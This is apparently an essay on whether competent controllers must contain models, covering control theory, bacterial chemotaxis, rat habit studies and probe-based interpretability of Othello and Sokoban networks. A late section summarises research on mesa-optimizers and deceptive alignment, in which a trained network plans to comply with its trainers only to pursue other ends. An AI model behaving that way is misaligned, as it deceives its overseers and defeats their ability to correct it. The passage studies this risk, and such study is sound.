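Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer published one such experiment in 2007. Each agent encountered two smells and two kinds of food, and had to open its mouth for the edible kind and keep it shut for the inedible kind. The pairing of smells and foods reversed without warning during the agent's life, so a fixed response to each smell could not succeed for long. The simplest successful agents had three neurons.

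To analyse one of them, the experimenters held a smell constant for longer than the agent had ever encountered and observed where its neural activity settled. They then recorded the activity at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment signal. The recorded states formed separate clusters, and the links between them formed a small machine with two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food. After a punishment, the network could move from one cycle to the other. Its activity therefore showed which smell currently meant food.

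Beer and Williams analysed a different task in 2015, in which an agent watched one object fall and then had to catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger. Early in the second object's fall, the activity of the agent's network headed towards the same state whatever the first object's size. Later, it could head towards either of two states, one for catching and one for avoiding. The first object's size affected the outcome after the object had disappeared, so the network must have kept some trace of that size.

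This agrees with Nayebi's result that a capable agent must remember whatever distinguishes histories that call for different actions. Both networks contain nontrivial information about their surroundings that nobody deliberately put there. The information concerns a hidden fact, such as which smell means food or how large the first object was, but neither analysis describes the network as predicting the results of both available actions and comparing them.

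### Mirroring a disturbance that nobody measures

William Powers founded perceptual control theory in the 1970s on the idea that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. On this view they don't need to calculate the right action in advance, because feedback leads them to it. The commenter who cited the thermostat as an objection to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly argues that the theorem's regulator works "in the dark" because it can't observe the outcome it is supposed to control. In practice, the commenter adds, unmodelled influences always affect the outcome.

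A tracking task shows how much a loop can do without this information. A person moves a handle to hold a cursor on a mark while a computer pushes the cursor away. Let *c* be the cursor's distance from the mark, *h* the position of the handle, *d* the push and *b* the distance the cursor moves per centimetre of handle:

*c* = *bh* + *d*.

Replace the person with a controller that sees only *c* and moves the handle at a speed proportional to it, in the opposite direction:

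*dh/dt* = −*Gc*.

The handle's position is then a running total of past errors, so the controller is an integrator. Suppose *G* is 10 per second and the push swings the cursor 10 cm to either side every ten seconds. The same controller gives these results for three different handles:

| Cursor movement per cm of handle (*b*) | Swing left in the cursor | Swing of the handle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 cm | 19.8 cm |
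| 1 | 0.6 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 2 | 0.3 cm | 5.0 cm |

With *b* = 1, the loop removes about 94% of the disturbance. The handle's movement is almost a mirror image of the push, with a correlation of −0.998, although the controller never measures the push. The controller measures only the cursor, whose correlation with the handle is zero over whole cycles. An experimenter therefore could not find the cause of the handle's movements by correlating them with the controller's input.

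The handle's position tracks only the push divided by *b*, so neither value can be worked out from the position alone. The same is true of the integral term in the worked example of Francis and Wonham's principle.

### What the loop presupposes

The controller works with three different handles, but not with every handle. If *b* is −1, so that pushing the handle right moves the cursor left, each correction increases the error, and the distance from the mark nearly triples every tenth of a second.

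Delay sets another limit. Suppose that the controller responds to where the cursor was τ seconds ago. The integrator already makes the handle's response lag a quarter of a cycle behind a steady oscillation in the cursor. If the delay adds another quarter, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction. This happens at the frequency π/2τ (in radians per second), where the loop multiplies an oscillation by *bG* divided by that frequency. The oscillation dies away only if this factor is less than 1, and a reversed handle fails at any delay, so the loop settles if

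0 < *bG*τ < π/2, or about 1.57.

The condition combines the sign of the response, the strength of the plant and the delay. It also shows the price of accuracy. For a handle with *b* = 1 and the same disturbance as before:

| Sensitivity *G* (per second) | Swing left in the cursor without delay | Longest delay the loop can have |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 cm | 0.79 s |
| 5 | 1.2 cm | 0.31 s |
| 10 | 0.6 cm | 0.16 s |
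| 20 | 0.3 cm | 0.08 s |

People take roughly 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see, so a person who followed this rule with a sensitivity of 10 would make the cursor swing more and more widely.

The designer must therefore know which way the handle works and have upper limits on its strength and on the delay. This is much less information than a transition model contains. A loop with a sensitivity of 5 and a delay of 0.1 seconds settles for any *b* between 0 and 3.1. Someone who saw the loop settle could infer that *b* lay in this range, but could not predict whether a push of 1 cm would move the cursor by 1 mm or 3 cm. A controller could instead find the correct sign by trying both, but it would then be learning something about its plant.

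### Fliess and Join's one-line model

The French engineers Michel Fliess and Cédric Join took this economy further with a method they call "model-free control". As Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, explain, the method replaces the complicated and mostly unknown equations of the plant with one line:

*dy/dt* = *F* + α*u*.

Here *y* is the outcome, *u* is the control and α is a constant that the engineer chooses by trial and error so that α*u* and *dy/dt* are of similar size. *F* contains everything else, including the unknown parts of the plant and all the disturbances. The controller doesn't separate them.

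It estimates *F* again at every moment. The simplest estimate, which *Model-Free Control Design Procedure Applied to Lateral Vehicle Control* (2023) applies to steering a vehicle, is the measured rate of change minus α times the last control. The controller then chooses *u* to cancel this estimate and to reduce the remaining error at a chosen rate. According to *Model-Free Control as a Service in the Industrial Internet of Things* (2020), the error then obeys

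*de/dt* + *Ke* = *F* − *F* (estimated),

where *K* is the chosen rate. If the estimate is exact, the error fades to zero at that rate, and if *F* changes faster than the controller can estimate it, an error remains.

In the heated room from the start, *y* is the indoor temperature and *u* the valve setting. Let α be 1 and *K* be 0.5 per hour. The room is at 20 °C with the valve at 2 when the outdoor temperature falls suddenly from 0 to −10 °C:

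| Hours since the cold arrived | Indoor temperature | Estimate of *F* | New valve setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 °C | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 19.0 °C | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 19.6 °C | −2.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 19.7 °C | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 19.9 °C | −3.0 | 3.0 |

The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but within an hour *F* reflects the greater heat loss. The room returns to 20 °C, which requires the valve to be at exactly 3.

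Substituting the estimate of *F* into the control rule gives

*u* (new) = *u* (last) − (last change in temperature)/α + *K* × (20 − *x*)/α.

Each new valve setting is the last one plus a correction, so the setting contains a running total of past gaps. In this simple form, the method amounts to an ordinary controller with an integrator. Fliess and Join draw a similar connection and use it to explain why PID controllers work so well in industry.

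The constant α has to meet much the same conditions as the sensitivity of the tracking loop. In the heated room, with *K* at 0.5 and no limits on the valve, α must have the same sign as the radiator's true strength and be at least about two-thirds as large. Too large a value only slows the response. *Dynamic compensation and homeostasis* (2018) says that α doesn't need precise estimation, which is true within these limits. Fliess and Join also acknowledge that industrial control has always depended on engineers who know how the plant behaves.

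The engineer must also decide whether the one line should describe the rate of change of the outcome or its acceleration. Fliess and Join simulate a system that behaves like a weight on a spring. A controller based on the rate of change follows its target well when there is friction, but performs much worse without it. The rate of change was also a poor choice for a magnetic bearing, where friction is almost negligible. Fliess and Join also warn of severe difficulties with non-minimum phase plants, many of which first move the wrong way when the control changes.

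The name "model-free" is fair in the sense Fliess and Join intend, that the controller has no "good" and "global" model of the plant. They compare their equation to the short straight segments a computer uses to draw a curve without using the curve's equation. But the controller does contain a signal model of a constant, and its one-line equation also has a term for actions, which the internal model principle lacks. For any valve setting, the equation gives a rate of change in the temperature.

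The heated room shows how limited this equation is as a transition model. On a freezing day, with the room at 20 °C and the valve at 2, the estimate of *F* is −2 if α is set to 1, the radiator's true strength. The equation then predicts that the room will cool to 12 °C if the valve stays shut for four hours, close to the correct 13 °C. If α is set to 2, the controller still holds the room at 20 °C, but its estimate of *F* is −4 and the equation predicts 4 °C. The estimate makes the equation correct for the action the controller has just taken, but predictions for other actions are only as good as the engineer's choice of α, which can be wrong even when the controller regulates well.

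### The reach of a counterexample

The governor and the tracking loop refute the claim that every good regulator must contain a transition model. Nobody could extract such a model from either one, because the same controller works for plants that respond very differently to the same action. A defender could object that neither is a good regulator, since the governor lets the speed sag and the cursor still swings by 0.6 cm, but the tracking loop leaves no error when the push is constant.

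None of these machines contradicts the theorems as stated. The governor's valve still has a setting for each arm angle, as we would expect from the 1970 theorem, and an observer can still attribute beliefs to a Braitenberg vehicle.

These machines are weak evidence about agents with many goals. Adjusting Watt's linkage for another speed or moving the mark in the tracking task changes the target but not the rule, as turning a thermostat's dial does. Bechtel cites an argument by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio that long-range planning and other tasks that concern absent things need higher-level representations than the governor's arms. Beer's agent that had to remember an object's size faced a simple version of such a task.

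The tracking loop would fail at any goal that allows no correction, and the bets of Richens and colleagues allow none. Suppose it must move the cursor exactly 5 cm with one movement of the handle. The handle has to move 10 cm if *b* is 0.5, and 2.5 cm if *b* is 2. The loop holds the cursor steady with either handle, but nothing in it determines which movement to make.

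## Measurements on cells and animals

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a natural regulator. It swims towards food, although it is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter from a course on biological circuits, explains how it does this. The cell swims forward for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second and then sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises as it swims, it tumbles less often, so runs towards the chemical last longer.

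When the concentration jumps to a higher level and stays there, the cell almost stops tumbling, but over the next few minutes it returns to its old rate. Biologists call this exact adaptation. Without it, a high background concentration would suppress tumbling permanently, and the cell could not respond to a further rise. Adaptation lets the cell sense gradients at background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

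### Methyl groups as a running total

Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which causes tumbling when it is active. When an attractant binds to the receptors, they quickly become less active. Over minutes, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In Biocircuits' simplest model of robust adaptation, CheR always works at full speed and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. The first assumption is plausible because the cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes.

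A few invented numbers show why this works. Let *M* be the average number of tags on a receptor, *L* the effect of the attractant in the same units, and *A* = *M* − *L* the receptors' activity, which cannot fall below 0. If CheR adds tags at a rate *R* and CheB removes them at a rate *B* × *A*, then

*dM/dt* = *R* − *BA* = *B*(*A*₀ − *A*), where *A*₀ = *R*/*B*.

The number of tags stops changing only when the activity is back at *A*₀, whatever the attractant concentration. This number therefore acts as an integrator, keeping a running total of past errors. If CheB removed tags from all receptors alike, *M* would settle at *R*/*B* in any environment and nothing would offset the attractant.

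With *B* = 2 per minute, a sudden increase in *L* from 0 to 4 has these effects:

| CheR's rate *R* (per minute) | Activity before | Time with no activity | Activity once settled | Tags before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 min | 0.5 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 min | 1 | 1 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 min | 2 | 2 and 6 |

More CheR raises the baseline activity and shortens the silence, but the activity always returns to its earlier value. The number of tags always rises by 4, the same amount as the attractant. Someone who knew *R* and *B* could work out the present attractant concentration from the number of tags.

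The integrator is a signal model of a constant, and its crudeness helps the bacterium. If the attractant rises steadily by 0.5 a minute and *R* is 1, the activity settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the cell tumbles less for as long as conditions improve. An engineer would regard this as an error and remove it with a second integrator, but the bacterium would then return to its normal tumbling rate halfway up a steady slope and stop climbing.

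### Changing the protein levels

Several early theories of adaptation worked only if the cell had exactly the right amount of each protein. Barkai and Leibler (*Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, 1997) proposed that exact adaptation follows from the structure of the network, without such tuning. In thousands of simulations they changed the rates in their model at random, and adaptation often stayed nearly exact even when the combined changes reached a factor of 10,000 or more. The adaptation time, however, varied widely.

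Alon and colleagues tested the idea on living cells in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR from one strain, which then neither tumbled nor adapted, and put the gene back in a form whose output they could adjust. Then they added a saturating dose of aspartate, an attractant, and tracked swimming cells on video. They measured precision as the tumbling rate of unstimulated cells divided by that of adapted cells, so exact adaptation gives 1. Normal cells had a precision of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

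As the amount of CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times the normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one minute, and the baseline tumbling rate roughly tripled. Precision stayed at 1 within experimental error, even at about 50 times the normal level. It also stayed the same when the other proteins in the network were changed. Alon and colleagues then replaced CheB with a version that lacks the part through which CheA controls it. The cells still adapted exactly, so the feedback loop from CheA to CheB, which many biologists had thought responsible, could not be the cause.

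Precise adaptation seems to matter more for climbing gradients than the baseline tumbling rate does. Mutants without CheR and CheB tumble at close to the normal rate but adapt only partially, and they climb gradients very poorly. Strains that adapt normally but have an unusual tumbling rate climb about as well as normal cells.

Yi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that the Barkai–Leibler model has integral control built into its structure. They argued that any robust form of perfect adaptation needs some kind of integral control. Their co-author John Doyle told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof is "an old theorem in control theory".

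The experiment measured tumbling and protein levels but did not track the tags as they accumulated, so the integrator is inferred from behaviour, with help from what biochemists knew about the enzymes. The measurements also can't distinguish exact adaptation from adaptation that is a few per cent off. Other experimenters have found highly imprecise adaptation to high concentrations of serine, another attractant. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough.

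### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's principle is hard to apply to a cell because it requires a division into plant and controller, and a cell has no given division of that kind. It also requires regulation that survives arbitrary small changes to the plant. For *E. coli*, these changes would include new direct connections between the attractant and the motors, which an experimenter could hardly test. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) proves a theorem without either requirement.

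The theorem concerns a system with an input *u*, such as the concentration of an attractant, and an output *y*, such as the difference between the receptors' activity and its baseline. The system adapts to a class of signals if *y* goes to 0 for every signal in the class and every starting state, while the internal variables stay bounded. Sontag then adds these conditions:

- The system must detect changes in the input. In every state, the present input must affect *y*, its rate of change, or some higher rate of change, and the order must be the same in all states.
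- An exosystem must generate the signals, and it must keep returning close to any state it has been in. Constants and steady oscillations qualify, but a signal that rises forever does not.
- The equations must satisfy two technical requirements, which hold automatically for linear systems. Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones.

It follows that a change of variables splits the system into two parts. The first receives the input. The second receives only *y*, and when *y* is 0 it can generate every signal in the class by itself. A system that adapts to all constant inputs must therefore contain something that generates constants, typically an integrator.

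The detection condition excludes an easy counterexample, a device whose output is always 0, which adapts to everything without containing a model, much as the constant regulator satisfied the 1970 theorem without one. Sontag points out that engineers would often want such a device, since an ideal cruise control would keep the car's speed constant on any slope. A cell, however, often has to respond to a change before returning to its baseline.

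The phrase "a change of variables" is important, as a small example shows. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a study of another bacterium, mentions that some systems adapt without integral feedback, through an incoherent feedforward loop. In such a loop, the input raises the output by a direct route and lowers it by a slower, indirect one. For example, let

*dx/dt* = *u* − *x* and *dy/dt* = *u* − *x* − *y*.

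If *u* jumps from 0 to 1, *y* rises to 0.37 and then returns to 0, because *x* catches up with the input. The variable *x* receives the input directly and nothing from the output, so the loop seems to contain no feedback integrator. But with *z* = *x* − *y*, the same equations become

*dz/dt* = *y* and *dy/dt* = *u* − *z* − 2*y*.

Now *z* integrates the output and settles at the value of the input. The system does contain an integrator, as the theorem says, but the integrator doesn't have to be a single molecule.

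The two descriptions stop being equivalent when the machine changes. If the direct route in the feedforward loop becomes 10% stronger, *y* settles at 0.1 instead of 0. A machine physically built to follow the second pair of equations would still return to 0, because its *z* would keep rising until the output vanished. Sontag's theorem covers both machines because it does not require robustness. A finely balanced loop like the first would have lost its precision when the protein levels changed in the experiment of Alon and colleagues, so their result is evidence for more than the theorem's conclusion. It does not rule out every feedforward design, because a loop in which the slow route divides the direct route's effect, instead of subtracting from it, can also tolerate changes in its rates.

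Sontag applies his definitions to a published model of *E. coli* in which receptors are either bound to the attractant or unbound. The total number of receptors is the integrator, since its rate of change equals the output. He adds that the theorem isn't needed there, because anyone with the equations can find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful to a biologist who knows that a cell adapts and has to choose between rival models of the mechanism, since it rules out models without an integrator. A later extension covers approximate adaptation and concludes that the system must contain an approximate model of the input, so the argument also applies to real cells, which adapt imprecisely.

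Every biological example Sontag knew of in 2003 involved constant inputs. He suggested that the same reasoning could apply to daily rhythms, where a cell's internal clock would serve as a model of day and night. Such a clock would be only a signal model, like the counter in the building with a daily heating cycle.

### A controller built inside a cell

An engineered circuit allows a more direct test, because its builders know which part is the controller and can leave out the feedback for comparison. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built an integrator in *E. coli* from two proteins that inactivate each other in pairs. The cell makes the first, *Z*₁, at a fixed rate μ. It makes the second, *Z*₂, at a rate θ*X*, in proportion to the protein *X* that the circuit has to regulate. Each inactivation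 removes one of each, so it leaves the difference between them unchanged, and

*d*(*Z*₁ − *Z*₂)/*dt* = μ − θ*X*.

The difference is a running total of the error. *Z*₁ promotes the production of *X*, so if the loop settles, it settles at *X* = μ/θ, a formula that includes nothing about the rest of the cell.

Aoki and colleagues also proved that this pair is necessary when the chemistry is noisy, as it is inside a cell, where some molecules are present in small numbers. To bring the average of *X* to a set value in any network it is connected to, whatever the rates in the network and the controller, a controller made of chemical reactions must contain at least two kinds of molecule that eliminate each other in a reaction, as *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ do. The result holds for the average over many cells and for the average in one cell over a long time. Without noise, the pair is sufficient but not necessary.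 Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, describe a broader result as well known: for a large class of nonlinear systems, robust perfect adaptation occurs if and only if there is integral feedback.

To disturb the circuit, the experimenters made the cells produce an enzyme that destroys the regulated protein, and measured the result with a fluorescent marker. Fluorescence hardly changed in cells with feedback, but in cells without it, fluorescence fell by more than 40% under most conditions tested. The experimenters then connected the controller to a gene the cells needed to grow and cooled the culture from 37 to 30 °C. Cells with feedback kept growing at the same rate, while growth slowed significantly in cells without it.

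The integrator gave perfect adaptation only over roughly a threefold range of protein levels, and cells with the controller varied more from one to another than cells without it. Growing cells also dilute their contents, so the running total, *Z*₁ − *Z*₂, leaks. Suppose μ is 10 molecules a minute, θ is 1 and dilution removes 2% of the total each minute. If the total has to rise from 20 to 50 to offset a disturbance, *X* settles at 9.0 instead of 9.6. The necessity theorem concerns an ideal that no growing cell reaches exactly, though simulations by Aoki and colleagues suggest that the remaining error can be small.

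The controller in this theorem has to work with any network, so its design can't include a transition model of a particular one. The circuit that held the fluorescent protein steady also held growth steady, and its design required no information about how temperature affects bacteria.

### A lever and a spoiled food

Unlike a bacterium or this circuit, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food might know what its action leads to. That knowledge would be one entry in a transition model. But the rat might instead press out of habit, because past rewards have linked the sight of the lever to pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until something changes, so watching the rat press cannot distinguish them.

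In 1981 Adams and Dickinson published a test that separates the two. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food, so each group developed an aversion to one food. Afterwards, the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

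The design requires that the lever deliver no food during the test. If pressing had still produced the food, rats with an aversion to it could have learned from each unpleasant result to press less, which is ordinary correction by feedback. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. To press less from the start, a rat had to combine two facts, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with an aversion to the earned food did press less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so general sickness or fear could not explain the difference.

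Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less when the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that pressing stayed sensitive to the food's value if more presses earned more food, but became insensitive if food was available only after intervals of time, so that pressing faster gained little.

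Psychologists often describe the change as a shift from goal-directed action to habit. A habit in this sense is a mapping model, which assigns one action to each situation and does not represent the action's result. The rat would still regulate its food supply well as long as the food stayed good.

The evidence for the shift is weaker in people. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had failed in five experiments to make people's responses habitual by training them for longer. Insensitivity to the spoiled food is also harder to interpret than sensitivity. Sensitivity is positive evidence that an animal uses its knowledge of results, whereas insensitivity is only the absence of an effect and could have other causes, such as a failure to recall the aversion in the room with the lever.

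### A choice in two steps

In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced a test that checks every choice for signs of planning, without devaluing any reward. Each of their 17 participants made 201 pairs of choices for small amounts of money. The first choice in each pair was between options A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and for B the odds were reversed. On each screen, the participant chose between two pictures, whose chances of paying out drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

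The informative cases are the rare transitions. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins. A learner that simply repeats whatever came before a reward will tend to choose A again. A planner will tend to switch to B, because B is the better way back to the blue screen. If the estimated chance of winning is now 60% on the blue screen and 50% on the pink one, B is worth 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%, and A is worth 53%. The two kinds of learner therefore differ as follows:

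| What happened after choosing A | Learner that repeats rewarded choices | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Rare screen, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare screen, no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

Participants' choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat the first choice, but less so if the win had followed a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to the data, in which a weight of 0 meant pure repetition and 1 meant pure planning. The median weight was 0.39.

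Later work has challenged this interpretation from both sides. Akam, Costa and Dayan argued in 2015 that a learner can produce the planner's pattern without planning, by remembering which screen it last saw and whether it won there, and learning rules such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose B". These rules work because the chances of winning change slowly, so the learner can find them by trial and error. Such a learner looks up its choice in a table and never predicts where A and B lead.

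In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare showed that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of the two learners, and they found evidence that many participants do misunderstand it. When they explained the task in more detail, participants behaved almost entirely like planners. The median of 0.39 may therefore partly measure how well people had understood the instructions. Choices in this task alone do not reveal how much a person plans, because a learner that uses a table can also look like a planner.

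### Knowledge that a habit bypasses

The test with the spoiled food doesn't show whether a rat that keeps pressing after long training has forgotten what the lever delivers or knows and presses anyway. Overwriting part of a network can show whether the network uses a piece of information, and in rats experimenters can briefly switch off part of the brain.

In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross tested rats whose lever pressing had become insensitive to the food's value through long training. Just before the test, they used a drug to temporarily inactivate the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain. The treated rats pressed less for food that had lost its value, as rats do after short training, while untreated rats with the same long training did not. The drug can't have taught the rats what the lever produced, so they must have kept this knowledge throughout and been pressing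 out of habit without using it.

The rat here is a controller that contains part of a transition model but does not use it to choose. *E. coli* offers no parallel, because a cell without CheR cannot adapt at all and has no second way of acting to fall back on. The rat's knowledge covers only one lever and one food, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the rat could predict the result of an action it had not tried.

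## Networks trained without a model

A rat that presses a lever out of habit may know what the lever delivers without using that knowledge. A trained neural network could likewise contain knowledge that it doesn't use. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a practical reason to find out whether a network uses its knowledge, because they worry that a capable network might plan to deceive the people who train it.

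### Search, goals and deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to do that.

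Training is also a search through the possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens if this search finds a network that is itself an optimizer, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. Nobody wrote down such a network's objective. In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It may learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

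A particularly worrying case is *deceptive alignment*, in which the network pursues the training objective only as a means to some other end. To arrive at this by planning, a network would have to predict what its trainers would do if it misbehaved (they might change its weights, for example) and compare that with what would happen if it complied. This would require search and a transition model that covers its trainers.

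This suggests that a trained network can't plan a deception if it is only a large set of feedback rules, which assign actions to situations without comparing anything. The theorems about regulators don't refute this argument, because planning requires more than a model and the theorems are weaker than they are often taken to be. A constant model satisfies the 1970 theorem, and the internal model principle requires only a copy of the exosystem. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does guarantee a transition model, but only for agents that win a special kind of bet, and it doesn't show that they use the model to plan.

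The theorems do not require a competent network to contain a transition model, but a particular network may contain one anyway, so neither side can settle the matter from theory. A network that does no search could still be unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective. A moth that looks like bark deceives birds without planning anything, and training could likewise reward a network for individual misleading answers. But such a network could not work out a new deception for a situation unlike any in its training.

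Some researchers have looked for a better theorem, and Thomas Kwa offered a prize for one. The 2022 post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* quotes the statement he hoped for, which is that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Nobody had proved it at the time.

Harwood, who generalized the 1970 theorem, examined whether Francis and Wonham's principle could be adapted for this purpose in *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*. One of his objections is that the principle counts two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, as models of each other, even though smashing the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth. Harwood expects an agent's model to change when the world does.

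Harwood also retells an example of Thobani's about a radioactive rock on a beach. High and low waves alternate every hour, and the first one either throws the rock out of reach up the beach or drags it to the seabed. The rock's position then shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its decay shows how many hours have passed, so together they reveal whether the present wave is high or low. The rock meets the conditions of the theorem without controlling anything. Harwood adds that the principle describes a controller only once the system is on target, whereas an optimizer has to get there from a worse state. He concludes that the principle is not very helpful for this problem, so the remaining option is to look inside networks.

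### The Othello network

Most of this work uses a method that became well known through a study of the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models on lists of Othello moves. The network never received a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Using probes, the researchers could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When they altered the activity so that a probe would read one piece as the opposite colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a game.

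The network therefore held a record of the current state and used it. This is the same kind of model as a robot vacuum cleaner's record of its position. It does not include a plan, since the network was not trained to win.

### Reading a plan from a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around an eight-by-eight maze until each box is on a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there. Unlike a thermostat, the player often cannot correct errors after they appear.

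In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the maze, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. Each update of a square's numbers depends mostly on the neighbouring squares. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. They trained the agent for 250 million moves with rewards for getting boxes onto targets, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

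The experimenters would count the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find the plans, they asked from which side the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Because these depend on what the agent does later, the experimenters recorded whole games and filled in the answers afterwards. They then trained a probe to predict the answer for a square from the 32 numbers that one layer held for it. The probe had only 160 adjustable parameters, so it could do little computation of its own.

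The table gives the probes' F1 scores for the four directions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a probe is right when it names a direction with the share of actual cases it finds.

| What the probe could see | Direction of the next box push | Direction of the agent's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity for that square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.80–0.84 |
| The maze itself, that square only | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
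| The maze itself, with the eight squares around it | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The first row uses the middle layer for boxes and the last layer for the agent's steps. The network contained the information, and a simple function could not have extracted it directly from the maze.

Bush and colleagues also tested the rival hypothesis that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Much larger probes, given a layer's entire memory, predicted the agent's move one to ten steps ahead only a little better than probes given just the maze. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of where boxes will go.

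When the experimenters drew the decoded pushes as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Each route grew over successive ticks, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts met. In one level, the agent's first route sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the decoded route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two routes at first led to the same target, then one changed to lead to a free target.

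These examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent corrects a bad plan. In a broader test that supports the examples, the experimenters made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

### Changing the plan

A plan that probes can read might still have no effect on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity by adding the numbers that a probe associates with an answer. They added the numbers for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the numbers for the direction that leads into the long route at its start. They left the rest of the long route for the network to fill in.

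They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar size. There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection:

| Altered layer | Agent takes the long way (random numbers) | Agent pushes a box the long way (random numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
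| Middle | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Last | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. But the decoded directions did better in every layer, and far better for boxes in the last layer. After the alteration, the decoded plans also showed the long route, which suggests that the agent moved differently because it had formed a different plan.

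Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on an agent of the same type, trying to change single steps of its plan on difficult levels from the standard collection. A probe for the direction of box pushes scored 0.86, and altering the network's activity along the probe's vector changed the agent's move as intended in 49% of cases. The agent resisted some changes that would have got a box stuck against a wall. The figure rose to 82.5% when an attempt counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions could be produced.

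The probe for the agent's own steps scored 0.72, not much lower, but altering activity along the probe's direction changed the agent's move in only 7% of cases. Information can therefore be easy to read from a network without driving its behaviour.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they found strong evidence that the agent had a plan but very limited evidence that it searched. The agent sometimes seemed to consider one route before settling on another, but they could not find several plans present at the same time or a representation of how good a plan was. The levels on which extra time helped the agent were also not the ones that take a standard search algorithm the most work. They concluded,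 with low confidence, that the agent did not search in this sense.

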